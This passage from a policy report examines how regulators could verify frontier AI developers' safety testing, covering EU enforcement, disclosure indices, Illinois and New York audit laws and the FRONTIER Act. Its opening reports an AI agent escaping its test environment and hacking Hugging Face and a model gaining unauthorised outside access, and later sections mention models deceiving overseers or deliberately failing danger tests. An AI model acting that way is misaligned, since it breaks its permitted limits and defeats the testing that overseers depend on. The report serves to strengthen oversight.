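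Two incidents in the summer made the requests more urgent. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked for more information in November, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices.

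As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine under Article 101. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil-society groups urged EU leaders to go beyond requests for information. They argued that the strictest duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims such as evaluation results.

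That capacity is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Outside experts could add to that capacity, but 36 people could not closely repeat every important test by every large developer.

The Commission may also face a legal obstacle, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. The exemption is unlikely to protect the records of tests that a developer used to justify a release, because the act requires developers to document those evaluations. But if a company tests a model, finds something alarming and never releases the model, the Commission may be unable to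 demand the results.

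## How much do developers disclose, and does their testing match what they publish?

The leading American developers publish a good deal about their tests for dangerous abilities, but rarely enough for an outsider to rerun one. Little is known about how closely their testing matches what they publish. Researchers have counted disclosures carefully, but only a handful of mismatches are known, and outsiders noticed those by chance.

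### Outside testers, but no outside reviewers

The newest survey, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, collected public documents on nine companies up to June 3 and sent each a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies. For risk assessment, the category that includes testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed. The experts could weigh the evidence however they chose, so the grades are partly subjective, and the evidence sheets behind them are more useful.

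The sheets show that companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all described tests for biological and chemical dangers, cyber-attacks, automated AI research and misalignment, and explained at least part of their elicitation. xAI gave less detail and disclosed nothing on automated AI research. For the other four companies, the Future of Life Institute found no risk evaluations with published details. Z.ai did report that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws in real software, but presented the score as an achievement, not a measure of danger.

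The same four American companies let outsiders test their models before release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to the British and American government institutes and to several specialist firms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave any tester was between two and three weeks, less than the 20 business days the European Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. Testers of OpenAI's models need the company's approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into the system card. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of its testers' findings. OpenAI also said outside testing finished only after it had made the model widely available to its own staff, whereas Meta said its outside tests came first.

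Outside testers mostly run their own tests. They may confirm that a model is dangerous or fail to find anything, but they do not usually check the developer's work. The Future of Life Institute therefore has a separate indicator for independent review, in which outside experts examine the developer's evaluations, ideally with access to the logs and the right to repeat tests. It found no mention of one for any of the nine companies' flagship models. If the developer of the 200-task test had run it five times and published the lowest score, an outside tester with different tasks would probably have missed this, but a reviewer with the logs might have caught it.

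The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful, so a developer that described an excellent test but never ran it could get a good grade.

### How many evaluations could an outsider rerun?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct count of what developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model, such as whether the company discloses its risk thresholds. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

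The final average was about 41 out of 100. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. Of these four, only IBM made its risk evaluation reproducible. Three companies published evidence that their safeguards worked, but none made the tests behind it reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not rule out contamination.

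IBM's evaluation also provides little evidence about frontier models. The company estimated that an 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model had cost $10 million to build, a tenth of the training-cost threshold in California's vetoed bill.

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the index as evidence of an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims about AI are the hardest to reproduce. The counts support this only weakly. One in four published risk evaluations was reproducible, compared with two in twelve capability evaluations. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but they show that reproducible evaluations of any kind are rare.

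Wan and colleagues counted an evaluation as reproducible only if its code and prompts were public, so a company that gave everything to a regulator in confidence would have scored nothing. This standard is a reasonable test of what the public can check, but it may understate what a government institute could repeat.

The average was 58 in 2024, but much of the fall may come from harder questions. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions, made several of the others stricter and left only nine unchanged. Participation also fell, which is a clearer sign of declining openness. Stanford CRFM, the university centre that helps run the project, reports in its summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral were among the companies that submitted reports in 2024 but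 not in 2025.

### Promises too vague to break

Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps its promises unless they know what it promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

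Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. They also graded only what the frameworks contain, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. But their findings about wording matter under any standard. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and thresholds often depend on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The researchers found it difficult to predict what a company would do or to determine whether it had kept its commitments, so a company with no known mismatches may have promised very little.

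### Four cyber-security tests compared

The Future of Life Institute summarised the system cards and safety reports of the leading companies in enough detail to compare one cyber-security test from each. The table compares these tests on some of the items that a second team would need to repeat them. "Not listed" means that the institute's summary omits the item, although the company's own document may include it.

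| Item | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Muse Spark (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Cybench | CVE-Bench 1.0 | Google's "key skills" challenges | Cybench |
| Model version | Same as the released one | Same as the released one, plus one that refuses less | Google changed the model after its final tests and described the changes | Same as the released one |
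| Tasks | 35 challenges | 34 of 40 challenges | 50 in the original set; number in the newer, harder set not listed | Number not listed |
| Attempts per task | Ten | Three | Not listed | Up to 30, with up to 100 submitted answers |
| Tools | Not listed for this test | Linux machine with hacking tools | Command line, Python and web search | Command line and Python; the model may install software |
| Token or time limit | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
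| Score that would change the decision | Not applicable: the framework requires no decision on cyber risk | Not listed | An alert threshold, which the model reached; score not listed | Not listed |

A second team could reproduce OpenAI's test most closely, but it would still need to know which 34 challenges to run, the exact prompts and the token limit. The missing token limits are the most serious gap, since AISI has found that larger token budgets can greatly improve a model's results in simulated attacks. None of the four entries mentions a dated plan, a stopping rule, a log of departures from the plan or an error rate for the grader. OpenAI came closer to a proper plan in its biological tests, where it set numerical thresholds in advance for some of the tasks most relevant to its Critical level.

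Anthropic and Meta both used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but readers cannot safely compare their scores because the number of attempts differed. The institute's summary describes Anthropic's measure inconsistently, as both the average success rate of a single attempt and the share of challenges solved at least once in ten attempts. The two measures differ little for Opus 4.7, which succeeded in 96% of single attempts.

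The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card refers readers to a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details of Google's methods. Reusing a method helps consistency, but a second team would have to confirm that Google had not changed any settings between the two models.

Better records would not be enough to check every decision, because some decisions do not depend on test scores. Anthropic based its conclusion that Opus 4.7 could not yet automate its AI research partly on its record of how fast models were improving, and partly on the judgement of the official responsible for its framework. The official had spoken to employees and watched how they worked with the model. Anthropic also ran benchmark tests of research ability, but did not use them for the decision. An outside team could therefore repeat those benchmarks perfectly and learn little about whether the decision was correct.

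### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how much can remain hidden even when a company cooperates with outsiders. The model could find previously unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 per run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic restricted access to the model and published a technical report and a risk assessment. AISI and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research centre, produced independent evaluations.

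Vishwarupe and colleagues nevertheless conclude that outsiders could not reproduce the claims that mattered for safety, because Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk report and the capability evaluations relied substantially on its internal methods. They call this the most cooperative disclosure arrangement currently observable, which makes it a stronger example than a company that publishes nothing. However, they are arguing for mandatory standards, and they do not show that any of Anthropic's conclusions were wrong.

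The outside evaluations strengthened the case that Mythos Preview was dangerous, because AISI used its own simulated networks and so faults in Anthropic's tests did not affect its results. But getting the model to attack a network does not show whether Anthropic described its own tests accurately or had sound reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The public could not check the reasons that were redacted.

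Anthropic's policy at the time allowed for some checking by committing the company to keep redactions to a minimum and give outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports. Developers can evidently also build repeatable tests when they choose to. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that in one evaluation Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 human-checked web documents to make the test repeatable.

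### When the tested model was not the released one

Every publicly known mismatch left a public trace, such as a missing report or a changed document. A developer that quietly dropped an alarming result would leave no such trace, so the known cases cannot show how common mismatches are.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, and later said that it experiments with many custom versions. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released version later ranked far lower.

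LMArena measures what people like, so no safety claim depended on the result. But a developer could do the same in a safety test by testing a weaker version than the one it sells. If a plan had identified the tested checkpoint by the hash of its weights, anyone could have detected the switch immediately by computing the hash of the Llama 4 Maverick weights that Meta released and comparing the two.

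Google, by contrast, disclosed that it had changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests and described the changes. A hash would have confirmed that the two versions differed, but only another test could show whether the changes had made the model more dangerous.

### When the report came late

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was honouring them. Wan and colleagues assessed Gemini 2.5 as Google's model, and Google was not among the four companies they credited with publishing risk evaluations at release.

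A testing plan and records with reliable dates would have shown whether Google finished the relevant tests before people started using the model, which matters more than the delay in reporting. The delay was apparent without a plan, but a late report can describe either thorough testing done on time or testing that the company completed after the release.

### When a promised step was missing

The most important dispute so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had rated the model as High risk for cybersecurity, the first time one of its models had reached that level. In such cases, its framework called for special safeguards to protect against the model deceiving people,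 sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company said that tests and the judgement of its internal experts showed that the model lacked this ability. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used tests of related abilities as proxies.

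Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since one of its less advanced models had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed.

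The two sides disagree about what the framework required, so rerunning the tests could not settle the dispute. A dated plan could have prevented much of it, because OpenAI would have had to state beforehand whether a High cyber-security rating was enough to trigger the safeguards, which proxies it would use for autonomy, and what score would count as long-range. Critics could still have called the proxies inadequate, but OpenAI could not have decided what the rule meant in the same report that announced the result.

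Developers sometimes leave out a kind of test that they normally run. Anthropic describes human uplift studies as part of its general process for assessing biological risk, and it conducted two for Claude Opus 4.6. The Future of Life Institute notes that for Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied on red-teaming and automated tests instead. Anthropic's description did not commit it to running every kind of test on every model, and it may have had a good reason to skip uplift studies here, since Opus 4.7 did worse than the already tested Mythos Preview on two biological design tasks. A testing plan for Opus 4.7 would have shown whether Anthropic decided in advance to skip them or ran out of time. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift study since the system card for GPT-5.

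xAI left out a decision. It published test results for Grok 4.1 under the headings of its own framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no risk level for the model in the system card. The institute also criticised xAI for having no procedure that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so its side of the story is missing. A plan with a decision rule would have exposed this gap before anyone ran a test.

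### When the promise changed

The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Its reviewers accused them of shifting their own standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

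Some of the companies answer that whether they pause should depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for the option of a pause, but only if other leading developers stop too and everyone can verify it. This is a serious argument, since a company that stopped alone might let a less careful rival take the lead. But the companies already had competitors when they made their original promises, and people who relied on those promises now have less protection than they expected.

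SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so a change is not necessarily a breach. A new danger or a better test can be a good reason for a revision. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. When companies do not publish a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

A testing plan could not have stopped the four companies from withdrawing their promises, because it covers the tests of one model, not the company's general policy. It could still specify which version of the framework applied to that model. If a developer tested its model under a rule that required a pause and then released it under a weaker rule, the dates would show that the rule changed after the test results.

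## How could a regulator check that published testing matches what developers do?

A regulator could find many mismatches by comparing documents if the developer kept a dated plan, full logs and a complete list of its test runs. To find the others, the regulator would have to run tests itself and question the people who did the original testing. The European Commission already has the power to do much of this. In the United States, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but auditors will only have to judge whether a developer followed the law, not rerun any tests.

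### An inspection in six steps

An inspector should begin with the cheapest checks, because these help to show which tests deserve an expensive one.

For the 200-task test, the inspector might need a day to compare the dated plan with the published report. The inspector would notice if the developer had moved the 25% threshold, dropped tasks or allowed fewer attempts than planned, but would not detect a false result that was consistent with the plan. For example, a developer could run all 200 tasks as planned, find that its model solved 52, and report 36 without failing the check.

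A regulator could detect misreported results by checking the raw logs. A program can recount the successes in up to 600 transcripts (three attempts at each task), while people read a random sample and every entry in the log of departures from the plan. They may find refusals that the developer counted as failures, settings that differ from those planned, or attempts that testers blamed on faulty equipment only after the model had succeeded. A dishonest developer could doctor the logs, but this is harder if it has to deposit a hash of each day's logs with an outside party during the test. A regulator also couldn't detect unlogged runs this way.

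The inspector then has to confirm that the tested checkpoint is the one customers use. Comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights on the customer-facing servers would expose a swap like the one with Llama 4 Maverick. But the same weights can behave differently with other settings or weaker filters, so the inspector also needs the server settings and should repeat the check some weeks after the release.

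Rerunning a random sample of tests shows whether the recorded scores would recur. The inspector should draw the sample only after the developer has handed over its records, so that the developer cannot alter the records of the chosen tests. Suppose the model solved 52 of 200 tasks and the developer marked 16 of those 52 as failures. If scores vary from run to run as much as Sonnet's did, a rerun of all 200 tasks would show a suspicious difference about 99 times in 100. A rerun of 50 random tasks would do so only about six times in ten. A partial rerun is therefore reasonable for screening many tests, but a result that decides a release should get a full rerun. Neither will reveal a weak prompt or a faulty grader, because the rerun uses the same ones.

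A regulator can use its own unseen tests to catch a developer that has trained its model to fail or refuse the tasks in a known danger test. Suppose the model solves 18% of the developer's tasks and 35% of the regulator's. The regulator's tasks may be easier, so the regulator should also run an older model on both sets. If the older model does equally well on both, difficulty does not explain the gap. Unseen tests are little help in checking whether the developer reported its own results honestly, so they cannot replace the earlier steps.

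Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. The inspector could ask each tester separately which results were surprising, who chose the final prompts, and whether anyone tried a better scaffold. One engineer might mention that a colleague's scaffold doubled the score a week before the deadline. But people forget, and some will protect their employer, especially if a company lawyer is in the room. Interviews are most useful for deciding which files to ask for next.

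### What a random sample catches

Suppose a developer publishes 100 test results and has altered 5 of them. An auditor picks 20 at random and checks each against the logs. The auditor misses the fraud only if all 5 altered results are among the 80 left unchecked. The chance of that is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

so the auditor catches at least one altered result with a probability of 68%. Reaching 95% takes a sample of 45. The table shows how much this depends on the number of altered results.

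| Altered results among 100 | Chance of catching at least one with a sample of 20 | With a sample of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | Over 99% |

Random sampling can detect widespread fraud but often misses a single falsified result, which may be all a developer needs. If ten of the 100 results decide whether the company can release the model, the auditor should check all ten and sample from the other 90.

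These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every altered result in the sample. That is realistic when the auditor compares scores with genuine logs, but not when the auditor can only rerun the test, because a small difference between the published and rerun scores could be due to chance. If the auditor recognises an altered result only half the time, the probability of catching at least one in a sample of 20 falls from 68% to 41%.

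Checking the accuracy of published results, however many are sampled, won't reveal that a developer left out the bad ones. Suppose a developer ran 110 tests and accurately reported 100, leaving out the ten most alarming results. An auditor could check all 100 and find nothing wrong.

A complete register of test runs would solve much of this problem. The software that launches a test would number each run before it starts and record the checkpoint, the task set and the time. The entry would remain even if someone stopped the run halfway. If the register had 110 entries and the report covered only 100 runs, the auditor would ask about the missing ten, and might learn that seven crashed and three scored above a threshold. Because the comparison covers every run, it does not depend on luck.

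The developer could still run tests outside the register. Large tests use a lot of computing power (the 200-task test could take up to 1.2 billion tokens), so the auditor can look for unexplained activity in the company's computing records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes records of how a company allocates its computing power among the information that auditors should be able to see. A small trial by one engineer would be easy to hide among ordinary work. The rules would also have to define a test run, since a register that included every casual prompt would be useless. They could require developers to register every run that uses tasks from an evaluation named in a plan or a safety framework.

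### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees are the people most likely to know if a company left a test off the register. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General or its emergency management agency that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the investigation.

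A tester who knew that the company had published the lowest of five scores could use this protection, because the act bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An outside contractor who ran the same tests might not be protected, since the section covers only employees. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

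The ban on misleading statements gives officials a reason to act on such a tip, and the logs and the register would supply the evidence. But the fines are small. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million, or over $40 million a month. Such a company might risk the fine rather than delay an important release.

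The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would impose a fine of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A false report that stayed online for 90 days could then lead to $90 million in fines. But the bill punishes only a developer that knowingly misleads readers in its transparency report, while prosecutors in Illinois don't have to prove that the company knew. An ideal law would combine Illinois's broader ban with the bill's daily fines.

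### What Illinois's auditors must do

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The act largely copies the California and New York laws but adds an annual independent audit, which neither state requires. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

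The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Section 10 requires the developer to follow its own safety framework. If the framework commits the developer to a cyber-security test before each release, the auditor must find out whether the developer ran one. The section does not require the auditor to repeat the test or judge its quality.

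The audit could still reveal a good deal about published results, because section 10 also contains the ban on misleading statements. An auditor who found records of five runs would have to consider whether publishing only the lowest score broke that ban. The same section requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify their claims more easily. That would help someone compare hundreds of published scores with the company's logs.

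Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The act does not mention access to staff or to the model, so a developer could argue that an auditor has no right to interviews or reruns. The developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect trade secrets but would make it hard to rebuild a test elsewhere.

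In Illinois, the developer must keep the audit report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required developers to keep detailed test records for a similar period, but the Illinois duty covers only the audit report. An auditor who arrives in 2028 may therefore find that the developer has already deleted the transcripts. The auditor can say so in the report, which must describe the information reviewed. The public and the state will see a redacted version of the report.

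The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet established such standards for frontier AI, so much will depend on the first few audits. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the audit duty begins. A trial would show auditors which records are missing while developers still have time to start keeping them.

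Illinois lets developers satisfy the act by following an equivalent federal standard instead, but, as DWT points out, only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Congress could still override the state law altogether.

### The bills in New York and Congress

New York lawmakers have proposed a similar annual review. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373 in May 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026), and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a matching bill, A11636, in July (New York State Assembly, 2026). Neither bill would require the reviewers, called third-party verifiers, to rerun tests.

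The bills would improve on Illinois's law by requiring the verifier to report any public statement about catastrophic risk that was inconsistent with its findings. The verifier would also have to say where a developer's framework needed more detail before anyone could properly assess compliance. This second requirement addresses a weakness in all compliance audits, that a company can pass by promising very little. If the invented developer's framework promised only "appropriate cyber-security evaluations", an Illinois auditor could approve the 200-task test, but a New York verifier would have to report that the promise was too vague to check.

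In late October, Gounardes and Wright introduced a broader bill. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would require state-licensed "frontier examiners" to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, even if they have not released a product. Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that examiners need legal backing because outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had received only limited information from the company and a few days to study it.

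The FRONTIER Act goes furthest. Its text, which Representative Lori Trahan has published on her website, names Representative Jay Obernolte as the sponsor. Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. At least every six months, the organisation would report on whether the company had kept its promises and whether its safeguards were adequate.

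Under the bill, a verification organisation would have to submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it intended to use to get a licence, and it could lose the licence for seriously departing from that plan. The bill would therefore require something close to a testing plan from the verification organisation, but not from the developer.

The bill is also the only one of these measures that explicitly mentions reproduction. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The bill defines an assessment as the verification organisation's review, so a second organisation could have to repeat the first one's work. It would rerun the developer's 200-task test only if the first organisation had relied on that test or run it. Both the developer and the verifier would have to keep the materials supporting each report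 for at least five years, which could preserve some of the transcripts.

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York verification bills | FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Proposed in 2026 | Proposed in 2026 |
| What the checker judges | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework | Compliance with the framework; vague promises; inconsistent public statements | Whether safeguards and risk management are adequate |
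| Duty to rerun the developer's tests | None | None | None, but the government can order a second assessment |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Materials reasonably necessary; the state can set further rules | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Official approval of checkers | None | From 2029 | Licence required |
| What officials can see | Redacted report | Full report on request | Full report and supporting materials |

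The verifier's level of access matters most for reproducible testing. A verifier with a right to use the company's systems could load the tested checkpoint and run the tasks, while one with a right only to documents would need permission to do so.

### Government testers

A government institute could do the technical steps without being paid by the company it is checking. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, already test frontier models before release. They can bring in government specialists on weapons and cyber-attacks, whose knowledge private auditors may lack. AISI's simulated networks are an example of the unseen tests a regulator would need.

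Both institutes were set up to work with developers by agreement, without a legal power to demand models or records. A developer can therefore decide which checkpoint to share and how long the institutes have to test it. The institutes also do not normally check the developer's logs against its system card. To do the whole inspection, they would need either new powers or a regulator that could obtain the records and pass them on.

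New York is trying to build its own testing capacity. In November 2026, Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University. The centre will independently test the most advanced models and bring together more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their home institutions around the state, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* says it will also evaluate safety frameworks. Its funding includes a $30 million gift and a $25 million state investment, which SUNY (2026), the state university system, announced in January.

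At the launch, Hochul argued that too much was at stake for the state to rely on companies' own claims. But the law she signed gives the state no express right to developers' test records. The centre can test any released model itself and develop better measurements for others to use. It could not tell whether the 36 successes in a published report were genuine without the developer's logs and the tested checkpoint.

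DIGIT, the state office that oversees developers, could ask the centre for help. It will need it, since Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time appointment only in September. The Attorney General's office has also created an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The centre could sensibly design and run tests, while DIGIT collects reports and the Attorney General pursues violations. The law would have to change to give them the records.

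### How much confidence an audit should give

An audit based on two days with the company's own documents should reassure people less than one that includes interviews, logs and test reruns. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers would know how much an auditor had relied on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
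|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier AI; matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
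| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

For the 200-task test, an auditor at the lowest level might rerun the tasks on a model supplied by the developer and accept the developer's assurance that it was the released version. At AAL-2, the auditor might check the weights on the developer's servers, read the logs and interview the testers. A determined developer could still hide a run, since an auditor can rule out serious deception only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research and trials that would make the higher levels possible.

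They also want auditors to choose their own measures, not just confirm the developer's, and to examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. A test of one model, they argue, can miss dangers that come from poor security or bad decisions elsewhere in the company. The argument is sound, but a broad audit leaves less time for each test, and a general verdict on a company's safety culture could hide that nobody had checked the decisive score. An audit report should list which published results the auditor recomputed, which it reran and which it accepted without checking.

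A conclusion can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding include its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold. The FRONTIER Act would similarly give a verifier seven days to report that an earlier finding was no longer valid.

A less ambitious proposal is a compliance review, in which an outsider checks only whether a company is following its own safety framework. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in who does the review, what information the reviewers see and how much they publish. They expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but acknowledge that reviews cost money, could leak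 secrets and may damage the company's reputation.

Illinois has in effect made a kind of compliance review compulsory. Such a review is a good place to start because auditors can compare a developer's promises with its records without first settling what safe AI development requires. Its weakness is that the developer writes the promises. A company whose framework allowed a budget of 100,000 tokens per task could pass with a test that greatly understated its model's ability, even though an auditor who compared the test with the best industry practice would object.

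### Who pays, and who is qualified?

The main cost of a rerun is likely to be the time of people who can rebuild the test machines, read hacking transcripts and recognise a badly chosen prompt. Many of them work for frontier developers, which can pay more than a regulator or a small audit firm. Computing for the 200-task test would cost at most $12,000, at an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens.

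Several of the proposals try to address this shortage. Until 2029, the New York bills would let developers choose any verifier that has no financial stake in them, giving the state time to set up accreditation. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would not have to hire a verification organisation until a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity for the work. The Act would also let these organisations subcontract specialist tasks. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether there were enough licensed organisations. These delays make sense, but they could leave several generations of powerful models without a proper check.

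A regulator with few staff could also compare the plan, register and report for every major release, then randomly select one decisive test per company to rerun in full. Developers would not know which test the regulator would pick, so they would have to keep all their records in good order.

In Illinois, and under the bills in New York and Congress, the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor that wants the same contract next year still has a reason to be lenient, because a developer that receives a bad report can hire someone else.

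Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between developers and audit firms. The New York bills would let the state impose such a waiting period on verifiers' employees. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

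The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers another reason to be strict. A licensed verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. This might attract more firms to the work, but it would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

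The most direct remedy would be for the regulator to choose the auditor and pay it from fees on developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. Fees on developers will also fund New York's oversight office, according to the New York State Senate. Either state could add the cost of audits to its fees. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they could not reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

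### The Volkswagen lesson

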